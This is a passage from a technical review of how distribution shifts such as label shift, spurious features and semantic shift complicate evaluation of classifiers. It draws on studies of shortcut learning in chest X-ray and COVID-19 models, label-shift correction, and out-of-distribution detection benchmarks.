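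The results may not hold for newer kinds of model. When Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues tested vision-language models without training them on the ID data, ID accuracy and accuracy on the selected images had a positive correlation of 0.94 for the X-rays and at least 0.62 for the other image datasets. They warn against interpreting this as robustness, because the models may have trained on neither set of images or, since many of these datasets are public, on both. The finding suggests that the subsets are specific to models trained on a particular ID set, so a subset found with one collection of models is not a general-purpose test of shortcuts.

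Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues write in their preprint that the positive correlation "is often an artifact" of combining different kinds of OOD examples, but in the NeurIPS version they write that it "can be" one. The evidence supports the weaker wording. The chest X-rays and CivilComments are good examples of such an artifact, but PACS is a poor one.

### Tables in place of photographs

Changes in P(Y|X) pose a different difficulty. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the WhyShift testbed, found that they are common in tabular data, such as census records. This may be partly because a table records only a few facts about each person. Two people with the same age, education and occupation may earn different amounts in different states because local rents and wages differ, and the table may have no column for either.

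If the relation between the features and the label differs from state to state, a model that predicts income from education and occupation will lose accuracy in a new state, even if it uses no spurious features and has seen many similar people in training. Photographs of animals largely avoid this problem because a raccoon has the same label at every site. With tables, an evaluator has to rule out such a difference before blaming a shortcut, and collecting the missing columns may help more than any method for removing spurious features.

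## Chest X-rays from hospitals with different disease rates: label shift

Two hospitals may use the same scanners and see the same forms of pneumonia, but one may have a much higher rate of pneumonia among its patients. If nothing else differs, the shift between them is a pure label shift, in which P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays the same. A model's accuracy can change a great deal when it is moved from one hospital to the other, but we can't tell from this change whether the model relies on a spurious feature.

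### Why a change in the disease rate cannot reveal reliance

Let f(x) be the label that a fixed model gives to an image x. Its recall for class y, the share of that class that it labels correctly, is

R(y) = P(f(X) = y | Y = y) = the sum of P(x|y) over all images x with f(x) = y.

The only distribution in this sum is P(X|Y), so the recall for each class is the same at the new hospital. Accuracy there is Q(1)R(1) + Q(0)R(0), where Q(1) is the share of patients with pneumonia and Q(0) the share without. Anyone who has measured the two recalls on held-out data from the first hospital needs only the second hospital's disease rate to calculate the accuracy there. Running the model at the second hospital would therefore provide no further information about the model, including about its reliance on spurious features.

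Suppose a model detects 95% of patients with pneumonia and gives a negative result for 60% of those without it. Precision is the share of its positive results that are correct.

| Share with pneumonia | Accuracy | Precision | Recall, pneumonia | Recall, no pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.775 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 0.915 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 0.635 | 0.21 | 0.95 | 0.60 |

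Two different models could produce this table. One bases its output on the lungs, missing 5% of the pneumonia cases and wrongly flagging 40% of the other patients. The other doesn't use the lungs at all and outputs "pneumonia" for every scan from a portable machine, which doctors used for 95% of the patients with pneumonia and 40% of the rest. The second model relies entirely on a spurious feature, but the two models will have the same scores as each other at any disease rate.

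Medical models usually output a score instead of a label, and researchers often summarise their performance with the AUC, the area under the ROC curve. For every threshold, the curve plots recall on patients with the disease against the share of other patients whom the model flags. The AUC is the probability that a random patient with the disease scores higher than a random patient without it, counting a tie as half. Label shift leaves the AUC unchanged because it depends only on P(X|Y), not on how common the disease is.

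Therefore, if AUC changes by more than chance can explain, something other than the disease rate has changed. The same is true of recall if the evaluator has kept the same threshold.

### How pooling hospitals creates a shortcut

Different disease rates matter much more when several hospitals supply the training data. Let h be the hospital and π<sub>h</sub> its disease rate. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a patient has pneumonia are

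[P(x|1,h) / P(x|0,h)] × [π<sub>h</sub> / (1 − π<sub>h</sub>)].

The first factor is the evidence from the image, and the second depends only on the hospital. If the rates differ, a network can lower its training loss by identifying which hospital an image came from. The hospital is then a spurious feature, even if pneumonia looks the same at every hospital.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied this using 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources. The recorded rate of pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai Hospital, 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% in the Indiana University network. At these rates, the prior odds of pneumonia are about 43 times as high for an image from Mount Sinai as for one from the NIH.

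When the Mount Sinai and NIH images are pooled, Mount Sinai supplies 91% of the pneumonia cases but only 20% of the other images. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without using any information about the lungs, therefore gives an AUC of (0.91 + 0.80)/2, or about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule on their test images.

A network trained to identify the hospital from the X-ray was right on 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images. It made particular use of the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left and right. Removing the tokens would not have solved the problem, because when NIH images were divided into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

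The table shows the AUC of their pneumonia networks.

| Training data | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both sources scored 0.931 on the pooled test set, but did no better within either hospital than a network trained on that hospital alone. Recognising the hospital can't help a network rank patients from the same hospital, but it can help in the pooled set. In about 73% of the pooled set's pairs of one patient with pneumonia and one without, the patient with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH. A network can rank these pairs correctly by recognising the hospital alone.

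A shortcut learned by comparing hospitals cannot explain all of the high pooled score. The network trained only on Mount Sinai images could not have learned one, yet it scored 0.862 on the pooled set. Most Mount Sinai scans were portable ones of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, so their images may simply have looked more abnormal.

The Indiana scores show that an external test alone is weak evidence about reliance on spurious features. The pooled network's score dropped the most between its internal and external tests (by 0.116), but its external score was still the highest. The Indiana data contain only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the pooled network's 95% confidence interval there is wide (0.745 to 0.885) and the ranking of the three networks is uncertain.

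In the same experiments, the network trained at Mount Sinai had a precision of 48% there and 1.4% on NIH images. Almost all of this fall came from the lower disease rate at NIH, which would have reduced precision to 2.0% even if the network had kept both of its Mount Sinai recalls. Zech and colleagues reset the threshold on each test set to detect 95% of the cases, so the equal recalls in their results don't test the proof above.

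### Matching disease rates to separate the causes

A new hospital usually changes several things at once. The disease rate, P(Y), differs. The scanners and markers associated with the disease in training may be absent or associated with different patients, which changes P(S|Y). Different equipment and a different range of illness (all the Indiana patients were outpatients, for example) also change how the lungs themselves look, so P(C|Y) may change too.

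Using AUC removes the first of these from the comparison. To separate the other two, Zech and colleagues drew five training cohorts, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and varied only how the cases were split between the hospitals. The "hospital alone" column below gives the AUC of a rule that predicts pneumonia only from the patient's hospital, calculated from each hospital's pneumonia rate.

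| Rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at NIH | Hospital alone | Network, internal test | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospitals have equal disease rates, the hospital does not predict the label, and the network scored almost the same in Indiana as on the internal test (p = 0.88). Every row uses the same new images from Indiana, so unfamiliar images alone are unlikely to explain the gaps of 0.10 to 0.26 in the other four rows. Those gaps depend on the association between hospital and disease.

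Much of each gap comes from a higher internal score, because the internal test sets had the same imbalance as the training data and so relying on the shortcut raised the score. How much the shortcut lowered the score in Indiana is less certain. The estimate fell from 0.732 to 0.641 in the worst case, but the confidence interval for each figure extends about 0.09 on either side.

Two hospitals with equal disease rates can still differ in how their X-rays are labeled and in which patients they treat. Mount Sinai's automatic labeling system counted an X-ray as positive even if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two sources used. Its patients were also older, averaging 63 years compared with 47 at the NIH.

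The problem can also arise when a network is trained at a single hospital. Within Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable scans taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department stored its images with black and white reversed. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

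### When each class comes from its own source

Matching is impossible if one source has only positive images and the other only negative ones. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups built such training sets by combining the few available X-rays of COVID-19 patients with older collections of X-rays from other patients. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021) examined what networks learn from such data.

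Their first dataset combined 408 positive images from a repository of figures from scientific publications and other online sources with 112,120 NIH images as negatives. Any consistent difference between the two sources, such as the style of the left and right markers, predicts the label perfectly. In the terms used for Waterbirds, two of the four groups are empty, so no training example contradicts the shortcut. A method that removes all information about the source will also remove the information about the disease.

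Their second dataset looked safer because its positive and negative images came from hospitals in the same region of Spain, though they still belonged to two collections made at different times.

DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both. The internal AUCs were 0.992 and 0.995, and the external AUCs were 0.76 and 0.70. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the networks lost roughly half of their advantage over guessing. The disease rate also differed between the datasets (about 0.4% and 1.6% of images), but by the proof above, this difference cannot change the AUC.

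DeGrave and colleagues considered other explanations for the drop. The size of the network was not the cause, because simpler models, including a logistic regression, had the same problem. The label might also have changed meaning. Published figures tend to show clear signs of COVID-19, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, which can be positive when the lungs look normal. But the drop remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

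These checks do not rule out unfamiliar images as a cause of the drop, so editing the images gives stronger evidence. One experiment swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted log odds of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from −13.86 to −0.01, which raised the probability from about one in a million to one in two. For the positive image, they fell from 10.00 to 4.37, which still corresponds to a probability of about 99%. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Because the marker is S and the rest of each image hardly changed, the experiment measures reliance on S directly, though only for one pair of images.

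DeGrave and colleagues also warn that an external test can miss a shortcut. When tested on the other dataset, the networks could still recognise a patient's sex and the direction from which the X-ray was taken. If either was correlated with COVID-19 in both datasets, it would raise both the internal and external scores. They conclude that genuine signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance. That is plausible, but they did not measure how much of the remaining external score came from shortcuts.

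The COVID-19 networks probably did little direct harm. In an article by the University of Washington's computer science school (Allen School, 2021), DeGrave said that they were rarely or never used clinically, partly because hospitals usually diagnosed the disease with a laboratory test.

### Checks on data and models since then

One response is to look for shortcuts in a dataset before training on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes "shortcut detectives", models that each test for one image property. If such a model can separate COVID-19 images from the others with an AUC significantly different from 0.5, the property is available as a shortcut. Sharpness and contrast were shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public dataset that computer scientists compiled, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. The method covers only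 the properties tested, and it doesn't show what a particular model has learned from the data.

The problem persisted after the pandemic. A year after COVID-19 appeared, a review found a lack of clinically usable models. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) names shortcut learning as a major reason and notes that more data do not necessarily help. The pipeline checks large collections of images automatically and suggests which ones a person should review.

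Other researchers audit the trained model. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) compare the audited network with two others. One learned the same task from data in which the disease was about equally common in men and women, and the other predicts the patient's sex. They rank the regions of the image by their importance to each network, then measure how closely the rankings agree. If the audited network depends on the same regions as the sex predictor, and the network trained on balanced data does so less, this suggests that the audited network uses sex as a shortcut.

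The measure tracked the strength of the association in the training data for chest X-rays, brain scans and photographs of celebrities. It can also detect cues that people cannot see. However, Achara and colleagues describe the evidence as correlational, and two networks can use the same region for different reasons.

Specialised training methods have been less successful. In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, none of them consistently beat ERM on chest X-rays from four sites. When the researchers made disease rates differ between men and women, the methods could not produce fairer models than ERM without losing overall performance. Achara and colleagues cite growing evidence that gains from such methods do not always last when the data really change.

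Evaluation on external data is still ambiguous too, and the OODSelect results for chest X-rays are a recent example.

### Correcting the model for a new population

Instead of removing the shortcut, Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Invariance*, adjust the model to the new population. They treat each pair of label and spurious feature (Y, S) as a single label with its own frequency. A change in P(S|Y) then becomes a label shift in the pair, provided that images with the same label and feature look the same in both places:

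Q(X|Y,S) = P(X|Y,S).

A network first learns to predict the pair from the image. Under the assumption above, Bayes' rule gives the corrected prediction:

Q(y,s|x) ∝ P(y,s|x) × Q(y,s) / P(y,s).

The correction multiplies the probability of each pair by the ratio of the pair's new frequency to its old one, rescales the results to sum to 1, and adds them up over s to get the probability of each label.

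Suppose half the training patients have pneumonia, and doctors used a portable scanner for 90% of them and 10% of the others. For a portable scan whose lungs fit both diagnoses equally well, the network gives a 0.9 probability of pneumonia. A new hospital has the same disease rate but uses portable scanners for everyone. The share of patients with pneumonia and a portable scan rises from 0.45 to 0.5, while the share with a portable scan but no pneumonia rises from 0.05 to 0.5. The correction multiplies 0.9 by 0.5/0.45 and 0.1 by 0.5/0.05. Both products are 1, so the corrected probability is 0.5, which is right because the lungs don't favor either diagnosis.

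The new frequencies Q(y,s) are unknown, so Sun and colleagues estimate them from unlabelled images with the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. The algorithm starts with the training frequencies and uses them to calculate the probability of each (y,s) pair for every new image. It then averages these probabilities over the images to get the next estimate, and repeats both steps until the estimate converges.

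To make this work better, Sun and colleagues calibrate the network's probabilities on held-out training data so that they match how often it is right. They also train the network as if all the pairs were equally common, because a network that had learned only the shortcut would not have learned enough about the core feature to adapt.

If S is known for each new patient, as age often is, the correction is simpler. Teisseyre and Mielniczuk prove that it is enough to multiply P(y|x,s) by Q(y|s)/P(y|s) and rescale. For an older patient, the correction depends on how common the disease is among older patients at the new hospital, not on how many older patients the hospital has.

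Sun and colleagues trained models on a version of Colored MNIST with a strong association between colour and label, then tested them on 21 populations ranging from the same association to its complete reversal. ERM's AUC fell steadily as the association moved away from the one in training. Methods designed to ignore colour scored about the same on all 21. The corrected model did as well as those methods when colour and label were unrelated, and better when they were associated in either direction, because colour was then informative. Results were similar on chest X-rays from CheXpert, where the task was to detect fluid around the lungs and S was the patient's sex.

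The results on standard benchmarks were more mixed. In the table below, the first two columns come from models chosen for average accuracy and the last two from models chosen for worst-group accuracy. MultiNLI is a collection of sentence pairs in which negation words are the spurious feature.

| Dataset | Average, ERM | Average, corrected | Worst group, before correction | Worst group, after correction |
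|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 93.2% | 95.2% | 88.4% | 93.7% |
| CelebA | 95.9% | 95.6% | 84.7% | 51.3% |
| MultiNLI | 82.7% | 82.6% | 76.3% | 63.8% |
| CivilComments | 88.0% | 85.0% | 79.3% | 74.9% |

The correction helped on Waterbirds, where the mix of birds and backgrounds differs greatly between the training and test sets. On CelebA the mix hardly changes. Blond men are rare in both sets, so the correction makes the model less likely to label a man blond. This helps it classify most men correctly, but it mislabels many blond men. Sun and colleagues recommend the uncorrected version of their model when worst-group accuracy is the goal.

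### Is using a spurious feature always a fault?

Sun and colleagues argue that a spurious feature can be useful when the rest of the image is ambiguous, as long as someone corrects the model for the population. Doctors use disease rates in the same way. In the first table of this section, a positive result is right 96% of the time at one hospital and 21% at another, so a doctor who ignored the difference would misjudge many patients. If a disease is more common in men than in women, a patient's sex provides the same kind of information, and a model that discards it will be less accurate on average.

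DeGrave accepts part of this. He told the Allen School that a model might guess that a patient is elderly and infer a higher risk of COVID-19, and that "the shortcut is not wrong per se". But he objected that a doctor expects the result to reflect signs of disease in the image and would not know that age had influenced it. The doctor may then count the patient's age twice, once in the model's output and again in their own judgement.

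Another objection is that the method can treat patients unequally. Two patients with identical lungs may get different diagnoses because one is a man and the other a woman, even after correcting for the population. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that some uses of a sensitive attribute are problematic or forbidden, but reply that people often ask for equal treatment because they want models to work well in varied populations, which their method can help with. This reply doesn't address objections to unequal treatment itself. The CelebA result also shows that average accuracy can hold steady while the model does much worse on one group.

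The correction can also fail because its assumption is false. A new scanner changes how images look even among patients with the same diagnosis and value of S, and EM may then wrongly adjust the frequencies to account for the new appearance. Sun and colleagues warn that a change in label quality could cause the same kind of error. The method also does not work on data like DeGrave's first dataset, where some pairs never occur. P(y,s) is zero for those pairs, so the formula would divide by zero, and the network was not trained on any examples of them.

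The method also needs training data in which S is labelled. Sun and colleagues tried it with most of those labels missing. Their report that accuracy barely dropped is true of Waterbirds but not of CivilComments, where worst-group accuracy fell from 79.3% to 66.6% when about 94% of the labels were missing.

Some features are unhelpful even if their association with the disease is the same in every hospital. Zech and colleagues give the example of a network that assigns a higher risk of pneumonia to portable scans. It might do well at every site, but the choice of scanner reflects what doctors already suspected, so the network's output would partly repeat their judgement. Relying on chest drains has the same problem, because they also reflect a judgement doctors have already made.

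The case for using S is therefore strongest when the feature carries real information about the patient, the new population's frequencies are known, and the people who use the result know that it includes those frequencies. In Sun and colleagues' method, the network trained as if all pairs were equally common gives the evidence from the image, which a hospital could report separately from any adjustment for age or sex. This would address the double counting, but not shortcuts that nobody has labelled, such as the markers in the corner of an X-ray.

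## New classes on familiar backgrounds: semantic shift

A classifier of cows and camels has no correct answer for a zebra, so its accuracy on zebras is undefined. Researchers instead measure whether the system flags the input as unknown, so that a person can look at it. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector that was developed for the European market and is shown a Chinese sign.

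This test can provide evidence about reliance on the background because flagging usually depends on the model's confidence. If grass makes a model more confident that an image shows a cow, the model may mistake a zebra on grass for a cow but flag a zebra elsewhere.

### Confidence scores and their error rates

A confidence score S(x) is a number that should be high for inputs from known classes and low for all others. The system accepts an input if S(x) is at least a threshold λ, and flags it otherwise. The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP). Softmax turns a network's raw outputs, one per class, into probabilities that sum to 1, and MSP is the largest of these. Because the probabilities cover only the known classes, the network can give a zebra a high probability of being a cow just because it looks even less like a camel.

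The energy score, which is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the raw outputs, keeps some information that softmax discards. Outputs of 10 and 8 give the same MSP as outputs of 2 and 0 (0.88), but their energy scores are 10.1 and 2.1. Other scores, such as the Mahalanobis score, use the network's internal features. The Mahalanobis score measures how far an input's features are from the centre of the nearest known class, adjusted for the spread of the training features.

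To compare scores, researchers often choose the threshold that accepts 95% of the test inputs from known classes. The false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate (FPR95) is the share of unknown inputs accepted at that threshold. Suppose the test set has 20 photographs of cows or camels, which are known classes, and 10 of zebras, which are unknown. The lowest MSP among the cows and camels is 0.55 and the next lowest is 0.62, so a threshold of 0.62 accepts 19 of the 20. If six zebras score 0.62 or more, FPR95 is 60%. With an uninformative score, the threshold would accept about 95% of the zebras, so chance level is 95%, not 50%.

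The AUC is here the probability that a random known input scores higher than a random unknown one.

### Familiar backgrounds without a known class

In *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Ming, Yin and Li (2021) varied how strongly background correlated with label in the training data and measured how well the trained networks flagged unknown inputs. They trained ResNet-18, a small image network, on versions of Waterbirds in which 50%, 70% or 90% of each kind of bird had its usual background. They did the same with handwritten zeros and ones on coloured backgrounds, where each digit had two usual colours.

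They used two kinds of unknown input. "Spurious OOD" inputs have a background from training but no known class. For Waterbirds these were scenes of land and water with no bird, and for the digits they were other digits on the same colours. "Non-spurious OOD" inputs, such as house numbers or textures, have neither a background from training nor a known class. The table gives FPR95 with the energy score, averaged over four runs. The column for unfamiliar images gives the mean across three test sets.

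| Training data | On usual background | FPR95, familiar background | FPR95, unfamiliar images | Accuracy on known classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 50% | 59.9% | 19.2% | 96.9% |
| Waterbirds | 70% | 74.2% | 37.4% | 96.6% |
| Waterbirds | 90% | 74.4% | 51.3% | 94.7% |
| Digits | 50% | 5.4% | 0.2% | 99.98% |
| Digits | 70% | 13.5% | 0.4% | 99.99% |
| Digits | 90% | 30.5% | 7.6% | 99.97% |

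Ming and colleagues conclude that a stronger correlation makes detection much worse. The digit results support this well, since the error rate for familiar backgrounds rises almost sixfold while the test images stay the same. The evidence from Waterbirds is weaker. Even when the background carried no information about the label, the networks accepted 60% of the empty scenes, so most of the 74% has some other cause. The 14-point rise is also about as large as the standard deviation between runs (12 to 13 points). Detection worsened even more, by 32 points, for images that did not share the training backgrounds.

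A third experiment used celebrity photographs, with grey hair as the label and gender as the spurious feature. The unknown inputs were bald men. FPR95 did not clearly change with the proportion of men among the grey-haired people. It was 70.2% when 70% were men and 71.3% when about 80% were men.

The networks' labels for the empty scenes are more direct evidence. They classified 93.9% of the water scenes as waterbirds and 80.7% of the land scenes as landbirds. Changing the background alone changed the output, so the networks had learned the association. But a network that has to choose between two labels for an empty scene has little except the background to use, and it might still rely on the bird when one is present.

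Ming and colleagues also prove that inputs of this kind can get any level of confidence. In their model, a classifier adds up evidence from the core feature and from the background. If the two classes are equally common and the core feature of a new input favours neither, the probability of the first class is

1 / (1 + e<sup>−2βb</sup>),

where b measures how strongly the background points to that class and β is the weight the classifier gives it. With β = 1, a background of b = 1.5 gives a probability of 0.95, and b = 2.3 gives 0.99. A classifier that ignored the background would give 0.5. The theorem shows that such inputs exist, not that they are common.

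### One network, several detectors

FPR95 depends on both the detector and the network. The table shows results for familiar backgrounds at the stronger correlations (90% for the digits, 70% for Waterbirds and about 80% for the celebrities). The last column shows results for Waterbirds with unfamiliar images. ODIN rescales the outputs and slightly alters the input, while the Gram score compares patterns among the network's internal features with those in the training data.

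| Detector | Digits | Waterbirds | Celebrities | Waterbirds, unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 43.0% | 74.7% | 83.7% | 47.5% |
| ODIN | 38.1% | 77.3% | 81.1% | 34.1% |
| Energy | 30.5% | 74.2% | 71.3% | 37.4% |
| Mahalanobis | 15.0% | 69.4% | 78.8% | 0.8% |
| Gram | 4.3% | 58.3% | 81.2% | 0.7% |

On the digits, the rate ranges from 4% to 43% even though the training data and test images don't change. An FPR95 therefore can't measure how much a network relies on the background. The two feature-based scores flagged almost all the unfamiliar images but still accepted most of the empty scenes and bald men.

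Training methods designed to discourage shortcuts barely helped. Ming and colleagues tried five, including invariant risk minimisation and group DRO. On Waterbirds, FPR95 fell from 74.2% with ordinary training to between 70.8% and 73.8%, well within the variation between runs.

### Newer detectors and language models

Those experiments used small networks and the detectors of 2021, but the problem persists. In *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025) compared 11 detectors on five datasets with spurious correlations, mostly using the larger ResNet-50. Their own method, SPROD, had an FPR95 9.3 points lower on average than the second-best method. SPROD was close to perfect on unknown inputs with unfamiliar backgrounds, so they concentrated on those with familiar ones.

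SPROD starts with a prototype for each class, which is the average of its training images' features. If most cows stand on grass, the cow prototype will be close to the features of grass. SPROD therefore classifies the training images by their nearest prototype and makes separate prototypes for the ones it gets wrong, assuming that a cow misclassified as a camel shares the camels' background. It then reassigns each image to the nearest prototype of its own class and recomputes the averages. The final score is the distance to the nearest prototype of any class.

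This can help partly because FPR95 depends on the known images with the lowest confidence. If cows on sand have their own prototype, they no longer look like outliers, and the system can keep 95% of the known images with a stricter threshold.

Something similar happens in language models, where a stranger with a familiar surname is like a new class on a familiar background. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, invented 20,000 people and gave them surnames that predicted facts such as their birthplace with a chosen probability. They trained models to answer questions about some of these people and to reply "I don't know" about strangers. As the surnames became more predictive, the models replied "I don't know" about strangers less often, and models with 1 billion parameters did no better than those with 100 million.

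Wang and colleagues also tested larger models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, on factual questions. The models were more confident, and more consistent over ten attempts, when the names in the question and in their answer often appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. This part of the evidence is only correlational because nobody controlled the training data, and shared articles are a rough proxy for a spurious association.

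### When the new class resembles a known one

A classifier might mistake a zebra for a cow because the zebra stands on grass, or because it has four legs, hooves and a tail. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the second kind of failure is built into the usual approach, because training doesn't require a classifier to learn features beyond those that separate the known classes. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it can separate without learning what distinguishes a cat from a dog. When they then showed it dogs, the features of dogs and cats overlapped heavily, and the Mahalanobis score gave an AUC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

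They also trained a simple classifier to separate known from unknown images using a network's features, which gives it information no real detector has. Even this classifier could not fully separate the more difficult sets, so the network's features had lost information needed to separate those images, and no better way of computing the score would recover it.

Ming and colleagues' theorem rules out this explanation by assuming that core features favour neither class. Their experiments rule it out only in part. The empty scenes contain no bird that could resemble a known one, but a 7 can look like a 1, and a bald man may have grey eyebrows or a grey beard. Their comparison of familiar backgrounds with unfamiliar images doesn't separate the two causes, because it changes the object and the background together. Comparing training sets with different correlations is safer, since the unknown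 images stay the same.

Varying the object and the background independently separates the two explanations. Detection research calls an unknown class "near" if it resembles a known class and "far" if it does not. In the cow and camel example, bison could be the near class and bicycles the far class, with grass as the familiar background and snow as the unfamiliar one. The table gives invented acceptance rates for two systems.

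| Unknown input | System misled by background | System misled by resemblance |
|---|---|---|
| Bison on grass | 70% | 70% |
| Bison on snow | 10% | 70% |
| Bicycle on grass | 70% | 10% |
| Bicycle on snow | 10% | 10% |

An evaluator who tested only bison on grass could not tell these systems apart. Comparing the same object on grass and on snow measures the effect of the background, and comparing a bison with a bicycle on the same background measures the effect of resemblance. A real system may be misled only when both are present. For example, if an animal's shape and the grass each add 2 points to the score and the threshold is 3, the system will accept only the bison on grass.

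The same cut-out bison and bicycles should appear on both backgrounds, so that only the background differs. Snow may still lower the score simply because it is new, even if grass never raised it. Training a second network on data where background and label are unrelated would help separate this effect from that of the association the first network learned between them. If acceptance falls by 60 points from grass to snow in the first network and by 15 in the second, that association accounts for about 45 points of the first network's drop.

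It can also be unclear whether accepting a near class is a mistake. *ImageNet-OOD* gives the example of a classifier that is trained on dogs and vehicles and is then shown a cat. If the classifier has in effect learned to separate animals from vehicles, the cat is a new kind of animal rather than a new class.

### Known classes that look unfamiliar

Detectors also make the opposite error and reject a known class because its background or style is new. To study this, *ImageNet-OOD* collected 31,807 photographs from 637 classes absent from ImageNet-1K, a standard training set with 1,000 classes. The photographs came from the same larger collection as ImageNet-1K, so they differ from the training images in class but very little in style. The researchers removed broader and narrower versions of the known classes, then spent 20 hours selecting by hand classes that people could distinguish from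 the known ones.

The table shows how well several detectors separated known classes from these new ones, measured by AUC, averaged over 13 networks. The known classes appear as ordinary photographs, artistic renditions or sketches. ViM combines a network's outputs with its features, and the nearest-neighbour score measures the distance to similar training images.

| Detector | Known classes in photographs | In renditions | In sketches |
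|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Energy | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| ViM | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.26 |

An AUC below 0.5 means that the detector usually rates a known class in a new style as more unknown than a class that is new. This comparison is severe, because a sketch is a much bigger visual change than another photograph. But the energy score and ViM still reacted more strongly to renditions than to new classes when both were about equally far from the training images. Enlarging a single photograph of an ostrich had a similar effect. The classifier still classified it as an ostrich with 98% confidence, but its ViM score fell from above those of 99% of the new-class photographs to above those of only 62%.

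This sensitivity to style probably helps explain why the Mahalanobis score succeeded in the Waterbirds experiment. House numbers look nothing like birds in a landscape, so a score that reacts to any unfamiliar appearance will flag them, just as it flags a sketch of a known animal.

Sometimes the goal is to catch any input that the model would misclassify, whatever its class, and then the system should reject sketches that the model gets wrong. MSP did best on that task, with an AUC of 0.77 for sketches against 0.51 for Mahalanobis. Evaluators therefore have to state which goal they are measuring. A single score also can't show why an input looks unfamiliar. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a 2026 conference paper, proves that different kinds of shift can produce exactly the same distribution of scores, and proposes a detector that records several statistics.

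Spurious correlations make this error worse for some known examples. Zohrabi and colleagues point out that a biased network can be less confident about a cow on sand than about an unknown animal on grass. FPR95 can hide this completely. On test data with the same mix as the Waterbirds training set, a detector could reject every bird on the wrong background and still accept 95% of the known images, as the metric requires. Evaluators should therefore report the acceptance rate for each group of known images.

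### Background and meaning in text

Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, draw a similar distinction for text. In their terms, semantic features, like "best" in a favourable review, depend on the label, and background features, like "movie" or "book", do not. They compared a classifier's MSP with a language model's score for how probable the words of a text are, given the texts the language model was trained on.

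The classifier's maximum softmax probability (MSP) detected new classes of news story better than the language model did, with an AUC of 0.79 against 0.60. The language model was far better at detecting a shift from short film reviews to reviews of businesses, with an AUC of 0.99 against 0.58. But there was little reason to flag the business reviews, because the classifier was slightly more accurate on them than on the film reviews.

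The theory behind these results seems to conflict with that of Ming and colleagues because the two define background features differently. Arora and colleagues show that background features cancel out of a classifier's ideal confidence, whereas in Ming and colleagues' analysis the background can produce any level of confidence. Arora and colleagues define a background feature as unrelated to the label, so water behind a waterbird would not qualify, and they class misleading cues as "spurious semantic features".

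They found such a cue in a task where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. In the training data, sentences that share many words usually do follow, but this pattern fails in the HANS test set. The classifier's MSP gave an AUC of 0.55, close to chance, because the shared words kept its confidence high. The language model's score gave 0.98, probably because HANS uses a few fixed templates that make its sentences look unusual. HANS contains no new classes, so an ordinary accuracy test would also reveal the reliance on shared words.

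### Confidence in unknown inputs and errors on known ones

Accuracy on known classes would not have exposed the shortcut in the digit experiment. With 90% of the digits on their usual colours, the networks classified 99.97% of zeros and ones correctly. If the test digits had the same mix of colours, the networks misclassified at most 0.3% of those on unusual colours, and testing each group separately would have shown almost no harm. Yet they accepted nearly six times as many unknown digits as the networks trained without the association did. Colour hardly affected the choice between 0 and 1, but it apparently raised the networks' confidence that a digit was one of the two.

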